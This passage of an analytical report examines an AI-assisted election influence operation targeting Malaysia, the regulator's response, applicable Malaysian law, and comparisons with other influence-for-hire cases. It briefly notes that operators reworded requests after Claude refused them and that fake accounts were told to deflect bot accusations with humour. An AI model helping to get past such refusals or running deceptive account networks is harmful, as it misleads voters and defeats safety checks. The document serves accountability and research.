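"Pursued" could also mean anything from meeting with officials to asking Claude to draft a proposal that nobody sent. Anthropic gives no date, price or description of the service offered.

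The platform's disguise as a tool against disinformation suggests that the operators might have offered the regulator software for monitoring social media, which would be useful to an agency that asks social media companies to remove content. An official could have read such a proposal without learning about the fake accounts. The operators might also have hoped to offer more than monitoring, but no published evidence shows that they did.

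BBS's line of work would have made such an offer plausible. Samanyolu Haber's *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026), from a Turkish news site, says the company's corporate information describes cybersecurity services for public institutions, banks, energy companies and telecommunications. A legitimate firm with that profile could approach a foreign regulator without attracting suspicion, which is also why someone else might have wanted to use its name.

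Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) summarises the MCMC's 11 September statement as a denial of involvement in any activity to influence political sentiment. That denial doesn't rule out the commission having received a sales pitch. The commission doesn't appear to have said publicly whether BBS or anyone else ever contacted it to offer the platform.

If it did receive a proposal, that would not make it the client, because an attempt to win a contract suggests that the operators did not yet have one, at least for the service they were offering. But the proposal could name a company, a contact person and perhaps a Malaysian partner, which would help identify the seller more than most of what Anthropic has published.

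### Did Anthropic clear Anwar and his government?

Two Turkish articles from 11 September report that Anthropic said it had no evidence that Anwar or the Malaysian government had ordered the operation. 12punto also lists Anwar's party, and reports Anthropic as saying that nobody knew who had financed the work. Samanyolu Haber lists the prime minister's office instead of the party, and adds that the report "particularly emphasised" that Anthropic could not determine who had requested the million views.

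Anthropic's report, as it stood in December 2026, contains none of these statements in its account of the Malaysian case. It mentions the prime minister only in connection with the request for views and neither accuses nor clears him.

The two articles probably share a source. Both use the phrase "publicly available election results," which does not appear in Anthropic's account, to distinguish those results from the other data the operators loaded into the platform. One site may have drawn on the other, or both may have used the same news story or automatically generated summary.

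12punto's statement could have come from a mix-up with other cases in Anthropic's report. In the case just before the Malaysian one, about the network of 70 fake news sites, Anthropic says it could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content and had found no evidence that any government directed it. In the Bangladeshi case, it says it found no proof that the party that benefited had directed or funded the work. Together, these passages cover almost everything in 12punto's statement.

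The 12punto article similarly seems to have changed what another caveat refers to. It says Anthropic stressed that it could not verify whether the million views on Anwar's account were real, but in the report that warning concerns the dashboard's figures for an unnamed senior official. This makes a mix-up more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic could also have made the statement to a journalist, or removed it from the report after publication. A copy of the report archived on 10 or 11 September would show whether the statement was originally included. Citing Anthropic as having cleared Anwar is unjustified until someone finds such a copy or another original source.

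Even if Anthropic did make the statement, it would not settle the question, because Anthropic would have seen only what the operators typed into Claude. A client could have given them instructions by telephone or through an intermediary. Anthropic's failure to clear Anwar is also not evidence against him.

### Four explanations

The clues are compatible with several accounts of why the operators did the work.

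| Explanation | Request for a million views | Dossiers | Approach to the MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A political client paid for the work | The client wanted Anwar to look popular | The client wanted to damage the targets | The operators were seeking a second customer |
| The operators were demonstrating the platform to win a client | They chose a prominent account as a sample | They were showing a buyer what they could produce | The regulator was one of the buyers they hoped for |
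| The operators acted on their own initiative | They supported Anwar | They opposed the targets | They wanted money to continue |
| Someone misused BBS's name | No explanation | No explanation | A known company's name made the offer more credible |

If someone misused BBS's name, that would explain the company's denial, but not why anyone wanted the views or the dossiers. This explanation is compatible with any of the others. For example, a former associate of BBS could have sold the platform to a Malaysian politician, or failed to find a buyer.

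Anthropic reports no buyer, price or payment. The best evidence for a paying client is its statement that BBS "sold access", which literally means that somebody bought it, but companies also say they sell a product before they have any customers.

The dossiers also suggest that the operation had a client. The operators repeatedly revised allegations against real people, which would make sense if a customer kept asking for changes. A product demonstration would not obviously need those revisions. However, Claude refused some requests and the operators had to reword them, which may also explain the revisions.

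The sales documentation and the approach to the MCMC are easier to explain if the operation was a demonstration. That would also explain why the platform covered all 222 constituencies, since the operators could then offer it to any party. They may have created a thousand fake accounts, a large number for a demonstration, because they could reuse them for every later customer. Anthropic says the platform "primarily" targeted Malaysia, so it may have targeted other markets too, but Anthropic doesn't name any.

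Political conviction is the weakest explanation. People who simply supported Anwar might have inflated his view counts and attacked his opponents, but they would not have needed to write a sales pitch for a "political operations ecosystem". The operators could have been selling services to fund their activism, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that money was secondary.

The operation was therefore most likely a commercial venture whose operators were looking for customers. They may already have had one, but the evidence is too thin to be confident of that. They could also have started with sample work on the prime minister's account and moved on to paid attacks once they found a buyer. The order of the requests would help show whether that happened, but Anthropic has not dated them.

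## How did Malaysia respond, and what can its law reach?

The MCMC responded the day after Anthropic published its report, but by early December 2026 it had announced no findings. In the statement Haizan quotes, the commission said it would seek information from the "relevant parties" and then decide what to do within its powers, possibly with other authorities. It didn't name the parties or set a deadline.

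### What did politicians ask for?

Neow Choo Seong, Barisan Nasional's communications director, made the most detailed demands. He wanted the MCMC, the police and the government agency CyberSecurity Malaysia to investigate jointly and identify the operation's backers, whether Malaysian or foreign. He called for comprehensive laws against using generative AI for deepfakes, coordinated disinformation and astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion). He also wanted the government to explain what safeguards Malaysia already had.

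The Straits Times attributes the warning to the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a party in the Barisan Nasional coalition. But the article quotes only Neow, the information chief of MCA's youth wing, so it doesn't show how far the party's or the coalition's leaders shared his view.

Others treated the case as foreign interference. The call for an investigation that Abd. Halim reported on 16 September used that term, and the communications ministry later told Parliament that, according to Anthropic's report, a foreign actor had used Claude. But Anthropic hasn't said where the account's users were or who the client was. If a Malaysian paid for the work, this was a domestic operation with a foreign supplier. Malaysian police could question a client in Kuala Lumpur much more easily than a programmer in Istanbul.

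Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an opposition MP from Perikatan Nasional, pursued the matter in Parliament. When he raised Anthropic's report in the budget debate on 21 October, PKR's Amirudin Shari replied that "the parties involved" should explain the allegations about Anwar, according to Sheik Mazrul. Wan Saiful is not a neutral critic. Malaysiakini's *Bersatu MP skewers MCMC inaction over PM's foreigners subsidy claim* describes him attacking the regulator on another occasion for not acting against allegedly inaccurate remarks by the prime minister. But any MP could reasonably have asked his questions about the inquiry's progress.

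Neither the police nor the Election Commission appears to have announced an investigation of its own. Civil-society organisations don't appear to have said much publicly either, although the dossiers targeted some of them. Those targeted may not know it, because Anthropic has not published their names.

### What did the ministry tell Parliament?

The ministry gave much the same answer throughout November. In a written reply on 17 November, it said that the MCMC was seeking more information from Anthropic and would then decide on appropriate follow-up, according to the AFP story in Tjekdet. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) describes this as a decision on whether to take legal action. AFP's wording is broader and could also cover asking platforms to remove accounts or closing the inquiry.

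On 23 November, Wan Saiful objected that Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching was repeating her answer of 11 November, and asked how much longer the investigation would take. Teo gave no date and said she could answer only if there were new developments, Morden reported. She said Anthropic's lack of a reply had left the MCMC with nothing new to work on, and The Star quotes her as saying, "We cannot simply pluck evidence from the air."

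By then, 73 days had passed since the MCMC first said it would seek information. But the ministry doesn't appear to have said when the commission wrote to Anthropic, which office it contacted or what it asked for. Anthropic had had more than two months to reply if the commission wrote straight after its statement of 11 September, but about three weeks if it wrote just before 4 November, when The Star reported Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil's remarks about the request. The ministry could help Malaysians judge who was responsible for the delay by publishing the date of the request and the questions it contained.

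### Could the MCMC have made progress without Anthropic?

Teo was right that investigators need evidence, but Anthropic was not the only possible source. Anthropic had already published domains and account names, so the MCMC could have asked X who controlled the accounts and whether the artificial views ever appeared. The MCMC could also have looked for web hosts or advertisers in Malaysia that dealt with Malaysia Pulse, and searched its own correspondence for the contract proposal that Anthropic says the operators pursued.

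The commission may have done some of this privately. In September it spoke of approaching "relevant parties", but the answers in November mention only Anthropic. It could have said whether it had contacted X or BBS without revealing what they said.

The government had handled an earlier allegation differently. In 2025 Malaysiakini reported that fake accounts were boosting Anwar's popularity. The communications ministry dismissed the report, citing a statement from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that it had found no "abnormal activity". Malay Mail (2025) reported on 12 November that the government had told parliament it would take no action against Malaysiakini. In the same exchange, Teo said "we must accept" Meta's statement, according to The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM says deputy minister*.

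The ministry accepted Meta's word when it cleared the prime minister's Facebook page, but wanted more evidence when Anthropic reported a request to inflate his views on X. This looks like a double standard, but the difference is partly reasonable because Meta was describing activity on its own network, while Anthropic can't see what happened on X. To be consistent, the ministry would ask X the question that Meta answered about Facebook. Meta's statement concerned a different network and an earlier period, so it doesn't help with the 2026 case.

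### Why might Anthropic not have replied?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the MCMC's request, so the claim that it didn't reply comes only from the Malaysian side. Anthropic could have sent an acknowledgement that the ministry didn't count as a response, or the request could have gone to the wrong office. By 5 December neither side had reported an answer.

Anthropic says in its report that it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That statement covers all the cases in the report, so it doesn't show that any Malaysian authority received anything. Anthropic could have decided that sharing with the MCMC was inappropriate, since the report describes the operators seeking a contract with the commission.

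Legal caution may also explain Anthropic's silence. Its records may contain private conversations, payment details and unsupported accusations against named people, and a company would normally want its lawyers to check a foreign government's request for such material. But Anthropic could still confirm publicly that it had received a request and explain how Malaysia could obtain the records. Silence also hurts Anthropic, because the ministry can blame the company for holding up an inquiry that has other work to do.

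### Who should receive the evidence?

The MCMC would normally be an obvious recipient because it is the regulator and can demand information. But an investigation would have to look into an approach to the commission itself and a request to inflate the prime minister's view count. Under the commission's founding Act, the communications minister appoints its members, and the present minister, Fahmi, belongs to Anwar's party. None of this is evidence that the MCMC did anything wrong. But if it investigated alone, the opposition would find it hard to believe even an honest finding that nobody in government was involved.

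MPs had worried about the MCMC's accountability before the case became public. In July 2026, both government and opposition MPs said that amendments expanding the commission's powers did not add safeguards to match, according to *MCMC Act amendments approved despite bipartisan calls for stronger checks* (Morden, Buang and Sheik Mazrul, 2026).

The case for giving the evidence to national authorities anyway is strong. Anthropic can close an account, but it can't search an office in Kuala Lumpur, obtain a Malaysian client's bank records or prosecute anyone. If it withholds evidence because it distrusts a government, a private American company is in effect deciding which Malaysian institutions may investigate a threat to a Malaysian election. Withholding evidence would also delay an investigation, which would benefit the client.

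Disclosure to the wrong body could do harm too. An official connected to the operation could learn what investigators knew and warn others. A recipient could leak the dossiers' unsupported allegations or use them against the targets. A leak of the views request could also unfairly damage Anwar, because people might take it as proof that he had made the request himself.

Neow's proposed joint investigation would make it harder for one agency to suppress the evidence. But the MCMC, the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia all answer to ministers in the same government, so involving all three would not make the inquiry independent. The Election Commission is constitutionally more separate from the government, but its main work is running elections, not tracing payments or examining servers.

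A cross-party parliamentary committee could hear evidence in private and call the MCMC to explain itself. Teo invited MPs to submit evidence to either Parliament or the MCMC, so the ministry has already accepted in principle that the evidence need not go only to the MCMC. Such a committee would still have weaknesses, because the government has a majority in the house and members of either side might leak useful material before an election. It would also need police or prosecutors to follow up its findings.

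Anthropic would probably do best to divide the material. It could give the MCMC the technical evidence about accounts and websites, which the commission needs for its ordinary work. It could send the evidence about the contract approach and the views request to both the police and a parliamentary committee at the same time, so that neither could quietly ignore it. It could also tell the dossiers' targets directly what the operators had written about them. Anthropic has not said whether it has done so.

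### Which Malaysian laws could apply?

No single Malaysian law neatly covers a commercial influence operation, but several apply to parts of one if investigators can find a suspect and prove what that person did.

| Law | Conduct it could cover | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Knowingly sending false or menacing content in order to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone | Proving the intent, and reaching operators who may be abroad |
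| Online Safety Act 2025 | A licensed platform's failure to deal with harmful content | The Act regulates platforms, not the people behind fake accounts |
| Election Offences Act 1954 | Stirring up racial hostility to influence votes, or publishing false statements about a candidate | Nobody has published a post that clearly fits, and Anwar has not called the election |
| Personal Data Protection Act 2010 | Taking or selling personal data without the consent of the organisation that holds it | Nobody has established where the voter records came from |
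| AI bill | Not yet settled | The government is still drafting it |

Malaysian authorities would be most likely to try Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act first. An amendment that Parliament passed in December 2024 raised the section's maximum penalty to two years in prison and a fine of RM500,000, effective February 2025. The section could apply if the operators had posted a dossier's allegations on X to harass the politician it named. It would be hard to apply to artificial views, because someone who inflates a friendly politician's view count is not trying to annoy or threaten anyone. Publishing an accurate news story under an invented byline would be difficult to prosecute for the same reason.

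The Act applies outside Malaysia, but for people abroad it specifically mentions licence holders and those who provide communications facilities or services in the country. A lawyer for someone posting from Istanbul could argue that the client was neither. That argument would matter less if some operators were in Malaysia, which Anthropic's account doesn't rule out.

The MCMC can act against the Malaysia Pulse website without identifying anyone. It can ask Malaysian internet providers to help prevent offences on their networks, and it uses this power to have them block sites. It would still need grounds to believe the site was involved in an offence, and a block would not reveal who paid for it.

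The Online Safety Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires licensed platforms to reduce their users' exposure to harmful content. Its list of harmful content includes material that may promote hostility among the public or disturb public tranquillity, which could cover posts inflaming disputes about race or religion. The list does not include fake accounts or artificial views in themselves, so a network of fake accounts that only praised a politician might not involve any listed harm.

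The Act may also not cover X, the platform that mattered most in the operation. Malaysia's licensing rules for social media apply to services with at least eight million users in the country, and X told the MCMC in early 2025 that it had fewer. If it still has fewer and holds no licence, the Act's duties don't apply to it. YouTube is well above the threshold, but Anthropic linked only one video there to the operation.

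The most relevant provision is section 4A of the Election Offences Act, which carries up to five years in prison. It forbids promoting hostility between races or classes in order to influence how people vote. It applies "before, during or after an election", so an operator could be liable even if the campaign had not officially started. But prosecutors would need a statement or act aimed at votes, and an unused constituency profile in a database is probably not enough. The section doesn't mention the monarchy, although Malaysia's sedition law covers attacks on the rulers.

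Timing is a bigger problem for other parts of the Act. The Act makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character in order to affect the result, but Anwar has not called the general election, so nobody has been nominated yet. It also limits a parliamentary candidate's spending to RM200,000, but only from the official notice of the election until the day after polling, so a client who bought a year of covert work before that notice could keep the cost outside the limit. If investigators found posts aimed at the Johor or Negeri Sembilan elections, they would have actual candidates and campaign dates to work with.

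The Personal Data Protection Act may not cover the constituency profiles, because an average age or ethnic mix doesn't identify anyone. It could cover the millions of voter records if they contain names or identity card numbers. The Act gives stronger protection to data on political opinions and religious beliefs, which would matter if the operators had recorded how individuals were likely to vote.

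Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act applies to commercial transactions, so it is more useful against a firm selling a profiling service than against a party analysing voters for itself. But it generally covers only businesses that are established in Malaysia or use equipment there to process data, so it may not reach a company in Istanbul. It also exempts the federal and state governments, so it would be little use against an agency that had leaked the records. If the operators got the electoral roll from a party that had bought it lawfully, investigators might struggle to show that anyone took it without permission.

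### Would a new law have helped?

Malaysia once had a law better suited to some of this conduct. The Anti-Fake News Act 2018 made it a crime to knowingly create or spread fake news, and it covered foreigners abroad if the false story concerned Malaysia. Critics feared that governments would use it against journalists and opponents, and Parliament voted to repeal it in 2019. A similar law today could apply to the operators, but the authorities would still have to find them. It would also give the authorities more power to decide which political claims were false.

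According to EconoTimes, the ministry told Parliament that the government was drafting an AI bill whose aims include accountability and risk management. The bill can't be used to punish anyone for this operation, because Malaysia's constitution bars criminal punishment for acts that were lawful at the time.

It could still improve the next investigation, for example by requiring AI companies to report election influence operations to a designated body and giving that body a deadline for confirming receipt. That would avoid much of the present dispute about who asked whom for what. The choice of body would matter more than the deadline, because a duty to report only to the MCMC would preserve the conflict of interest. The duty would be difficult to enforce against a company with no Malaysian office.

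A narrower rule could forbid selling fake accounts or artificial engagement for use in politics. Prosecutors would not have to prove that any message was false or that anyone felt harassed. The rule would apply equally to supporters and opponents of the government and would not restrict ordinary political speech.

### How could Malaysia get evidence from the United States?

Anthropic's records are probably the best evidence of what the operators asked for, but Malaysia has no simple way to force an American company to hand them over. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty the two countries signed in 2006, Malaysian prosecutors can ask the American government to collect evidence for a criminal investigation. The American government could then ask an American court for an order.

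America's Stored Communications Act generally lets the companies it covers voluntarily give a foreign government account records, such as names and payment details, but restricts disclosure of what users wrote. How the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot is less settled. If it does apply, Anthropic might be able to tell Malaysia who paid for the account but might need a court order, or one of the Act's exceptions, to hand over the full text of the request for a million views.

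Whether a request succeeds could also depend on which Malaysian offence it cites. An American court can grant a foreign government's request for a search warrant only if the same conduct would carry more than a year in prison in the United States. Much false political speech is legal there, so a request based on misleading posts might fail. Stolen voter records or a bribe for a public contract would be much stronger grounds, but Anthropic has published no evidence of either.

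The MCMC could begin with narrower questions that don't require the content of any conversation. It could ask Anthropic for the dates of the ban and the contract approach, the field names in the voter database and the name on the sales documents. Investigators in Malaysia could follow up on all of these details, and Anthropic could provide some of them without identifying a private individual.

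## How does the case compare with other influence operations for hire?

Foreign firms sold political influence in Malaysia, or claimed to, long before they could use AI to produce it. Parts of the platform Anthropic described, including the fake news outlets and the software for running many accounts at once, have clear precedents in that earlier work.

### Malaysia before generative AI

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed on its website that it had supported Barisan Nasional in the northern state of Kedah at the 2013 general election. According to New Straits Times (2018), the company described a targeted messaging campaign about improvements to schools since 2008. Malay Mail reported that Barisan Nasional won 21 of Kedah's 36 state assembly seats and 10 of its 15 parliamentary seats, but those results don't show that the consultants helped.

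The claim drew wide attention in March 2018, after Britain's Channel 4 broadcast a secret recording of a senior Cambridge Analytica executive. According to the South China Morning Post, he said the firm had used shell companies to disguise campaign work in Malaysia, Mexico and Brazil. The Malaysian Prime Minister's Office replied that neither Cambridge Analytica nor its parent, SCL Group, had ever worked for Barisan Nasional or the government. It said SCL's Malaysian representative had confirmed advising one politician, Mukhriz Mahathir, personally.

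Mukhriz had led UMNO in Kedah, but by 2018 he was deputy president of an opposition party. He denied using the firm and said the representative, Azrin Zizal, had been his media officer at the trade ministry. The next day, Malay Mail reported that Azrin insisted he had worked for Mukhriz until 2015 and had offered to prove it. A general election was weeks away, so each side had a reason to link the firm to the other.

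The Kedah case is an uncertain precedent, because messages about better schools are ordinary campaigning and the alleged deception was hiding who did the work. But as in the BBS dispute, much of the evidence came from sales material and nobody admitted to being the client.

The Israeli company Archimedes Group is a closer match. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel*, Gleicher (2019) announced that Facebook had removed 265 accounts, Pages, groups and events, some of which it linked to Archimedes. About 2.8 million accounts followed the Pages, and the network spent about $812,000 on advertisements between December 2012 and April 2019. Most of its targets were in Africa, but *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections* (2019), an Associated Press story carried by Arab News, reports that researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found its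 most significant engagement in Malaysia. Neither Facebook nor the researchers gave a figure for Malaysia or named a client there.

Seven years before Anthropic's report, Archimedes was already selling mass account management alongside fake news outlets and supposed leaks. It advertised a product called Tarva as including "unlimited online accounts operation". *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes Pages that posed as news organisations and others that promised leaked documents about politicians. The operators of one Page said they were communication students in Mali exposing fake news there, but its managers were in Senegal and Portugal.

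A third operation appears to have been domestic. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked a network of 596 Facebook accounts, 180 Pages, 11 groups and 72 Instagram accounts to the Royal Malaysia Police. The people running it posted memes in Malay that supported the governing coalition and accused its critics of corruption. They presented some of the Pages as independent news outlets. About 427,000 accounts followed the Pages. The police denied involvement, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Royal Malaysia Police denies link to troll farm alleged by Meta*.

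Nobody has suggested that the police hired a firm, so the police operation was probably not influence for hire, but it shows what such work looked like without language models. Activity rose on weekdays and paused for lunch. Many of the fake profiles had little detail, and some used stolen photographs. The case also shows the risk of guessing an operation's origin, because researchers at Clemson University first suspected that a small part of the activity came from China, but Meta traced the network to Malaysia.

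### AI-assisted operations since 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial network that served clients in several countries. In September 2026, Anthropic added more cases, including LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that Anthropic says ran a network of 70 fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) each include a case with a likely commercial supplier.

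| Supplier | Known client | Targets | Assets | AI's role | Breakout Scale rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS, according to Anthropic (BBS denies involvement) | None named | Malaysian voters | Over 1,000 X accounts, a news site, dossiers | Building software, rewriting news, drafting dossiers | Two |
| Unnamed operator, 2025 | Several, unnamed | Several countries | Over 100 accounts on X and Facebook | Writing replies and deciding when accounts should act | None in Anthropic's summary |
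| LKM Company, France | None confirmed | Mainly the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Writing and rewriting at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| A marketer, apparently Kenyan | None identified | Kenyans | Fake accounts on one platform | Writing posts in batches of 50 | One |
| One person working for the UAE | UAE officials | The Muslim Brotherhood, the Sudan conflict, UN investigators | About 300 accounts, a front organisation | Writing reports, UN testimony and files on individuals | Three |
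| A for-hire actor in Pakistan, with others elsewhere | None named | Argentina | Facebook Pages posing as news outlets, commenting accounts | Writing and translating articles and comments | Low end of Four |
| Probably a private Chinese technology company | Probably provincial governments in China | Americans and Chinese people abroad | Apparently fake accounts on X and other platforms | Writing comments, editing images, coding automated logins | No separate rating |

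The UAE case may not belong in a list of commercial operations. Anthropic links it with high confidence to government officials, but doesn't say whether the person running it was a contractor or an employee. It is still a useful comparison because its range of work is the closest to the Malaysian platform's.

The table is weakest on who the clients were. Even in the French case, where Anthropic names an agency and has an article count, it could say only that some of the work might reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda.

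The OpenAI case in Argentina gives an unusually direct view of a supplier at work. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there. The user in Pakistan had received instructions calling for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Separately, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions, apparently for a colleague. OpenAI doesn't say who paid for the operation.

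### Did AI make influence operations cheaper?

AI probably lowered the cost, but none of these companies has published what a client paid or what the same work would have cost without it. Little of the saving is likely to have come from writing short comments, which was already very cheap.

A Russian operation called Cyber Front Z shows how cheaply people can be hired to write comments. Meta cites the Russian outlet Fontanka, which reported in 2022 that the operation employed several hundred people in St Petersburg for about $440 a month each and told them to post 200 times a day. A worker who met that quota would write 4,400 comments in 22 working days, at a cost of about ten cents each. Using a language model free of charge instead would have saved around $1,000 per 10,000 comments.

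Longer articles in many languages are harder to produce by hand. LKM's sites published in about 20 languages. One person rewriting ten articles a day would need 891 working days, or roughly four years, to produce 8,913 articles, and could not cover all the languages. An agency could hire freelancers instead, but it would have to manage them and trust them to keep quiet.

Operators also save by using AI to write software, and this was probably the larger saving in the Malaysian case. The operators in the Chinese case also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social networks.

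AI can draft a plan for an influence operation in minutes, but it does little to reduce the cost of offline work, such as paying local agents. OpenAI's February report includes a network linked to Rybar, a Russian group with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One of the network's users had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit a plan for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The ideas included local agents and large events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

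### Fewer staff, or more work from the same staff?

Anthropic attributes the Kenyan and UAE operations to one person each. The Kenyan marketer supplied the topics and hashtags, and Claude turned them into sets of exactly 50 posts that were meant to sound spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The marketer used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post, so political work was easy to add to an existing business.

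One Claude account doesn't always mean one worker, though, because someone else may have posted the material, recruited the client or managed the fake profiles without using Claude. The UAE operator paid for a network of about 300 accounts, which other people may have run.

An organisation can also use AI and still have a large staff. In another case from February, OpenAI found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers. A well-funded government can use AI to get more done with its existing staff, but small suppliers have more to gain because AI lets them offer work they previously couldn't have staffed.

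### A wider range of services

Archimedes already offered a broad package in 2019, so one-stop suppliers did not originate with AI. AI made some of the package more demanding and put it within reach of smaller operators.

The 2025 network used Claude to direct its fake accounts, deciding whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post based on the political views the operator had given that account. The operator also had the accounts respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots, and ran at least four campaigns through the network, according to Candid.Technology.

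The UAE operator went furthest, using Claude to help produce human-rights reports for an organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its list of trends that a speaker delivered ghost-written testimony there, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

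A long list of services can also hide how little of the work is done for a client. Anthropic says LKM's output had a "heavy focus" on Congo, but the 318 articles on the country made up less than 4% of the total. Many of the others may have been published to make the sites look like real newsrooms or to improve their search rankings.

### Did AI make the operations more persuasive?

Nothing in these cases shows that it did. They also give little sign that AI text attracts readers by itself.

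The Rybar case, which OpenAI investigated, came close to a natural experiment. A user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI. The posts weren't identical, so their wording could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 2,600 times.

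The older operations in Malaysia had larger followings than most of the newer ones. The police-linked network had 427,000 followers on its Pages without any reported help from a language model, while the Facebook Pages in the Argentine case typically had a few hundred. This isn't a fair test of AI, because some of the older followers may have been fake and the Archimedes network had years to collect its audience. Still, the comparison suggests that better writing does little to make up for a lack of time and an established account.

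The 2025 network is the best counterexample. Anthropic says the network's accounts "engaged with" tens of thousands of real ones, although nothing went viral. This could mean long conversations or bot comments that most people ignored. The operator was aiming for steady, long-term contact, so the lack of a viral post isn't a sign of failure, but Anthropic published no evidence that the network changed anyone's views.

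Human labour still seems to matter in the operations that spread furthest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that used a fake research centre. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published research appears to have come from local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

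*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* examines a different Russian operation with a fake institute. In it, Brandt, who formerly directed the American government's centre on foreign malign influence, says that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such work. That seems right for the commercial trade. AI has mainly let small suppliers produce more and take on more kinds of work, and there is much less evidence that clients get more influence for their money.

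### What is unusual about the Malaysian platform?

The Malaysian operation's size is not unusual. It had more accounts, at a thousand, than the other cases in the table, but Meta removed about 10,000 accounts for inflating the spread of posts before the 2022 Philippine election. The Malaysian operation's news arm was small, with one known site compared with LKM's 70.

Other influence operations for hire have also faked popularity. In 2022 Meta banned Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm that ran fake news outlets and charities aimed at Angola, Nigeria and Gaza. Its network appeared to have bought likes, partly to convince its backers that the campaigns were working. The dashboards in the Malaysian case may have served the same purpose.

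The Malaysian operation is the only one in the table known to have combined census figures and millions of voter records to cover every constituency in a country. Cambridge Analytica sold targeting in Kedah and Archimedes sold fake accounts, but the Malaysian platform put both kinds of service into one system and added a news site and dossiers. Anthropic hasn't shown that the profiles determined what the accounts posted, so the operation may be new more for what the supplier could offer than for what it did.

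Anthropic's September report describes a similar case involving surveillance. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, such as young people and clerics, and estimate their political leanings. The same project had more than 255 invented social media identities. Anthropic caught it at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used those identities. The case suggests that surveillance and influence vendors are both starting to combine profiling with fake identities, although S2T's apparent purpose was to monitor a population, while the Malaysian platform's was to sway one.

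The operators' approach to the MCMC is also unusual, because no other supplier in the table is known to have approached a communications regulator. Governments are common customers in this business. The Chinese company probably worked for provincial governments, and the UAE operator prepared documents for senior officials. But the MCMC regulates the online services that the fake accounts were deceiving, so any counter-disinformation tools the operators offered it would have been defences against operations like their own.

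### How selection distorts the comparison

These comparisons depend on which operations companies detect and choose to describe. In its 2025 report, Anthropic called its examples "representative of broader patterns" but also said it had picked them to illustrate emerging trends. In September 2026 it said its cases weren't typical. Choosing cases for their novelty tends to favour operations that used AI in striking ways over those that used it for routine tasks such as correcting grammar. Comparing cases chosen this way therefore exaggerates how much AI has changed the influence-for-hire trade.

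The low reach of the AI-assisted cases may also partly reflect when they were caught, because AI companies sometimes step in early. Facebook found the Archimedes network after it had been advertising for more than six years. Two identical operations might each be on course to gain 100,000 followers in a year. If an AI company stops one after a month and a social network stops the other after a year, the first will look like a failure by comparison, regardless of what each used to write its posts.

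AI companies never see some operations. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user later returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Published cases probably underrepresent the most careful suppliers, who have the strongest reason to run open models on their own computers.

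The companies' reports aren't independent samples either. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about activity that had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier removal. Sharing leads helps catch operators, but it means the same suppliers can appear in both companies' findings while others appear in neither.

The Malaysian platform's mix of services is therefore unusual among published cases, but it may be less unusual among all influence operations for hire. Other firms could be selling constituency targeting together with fake accounts and writing their code without Claude. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social networks have learned to do. Regular reports would give researchers a better basis for comparison if they also covered dull and unsuccessful operations, including those where AI made no difference.
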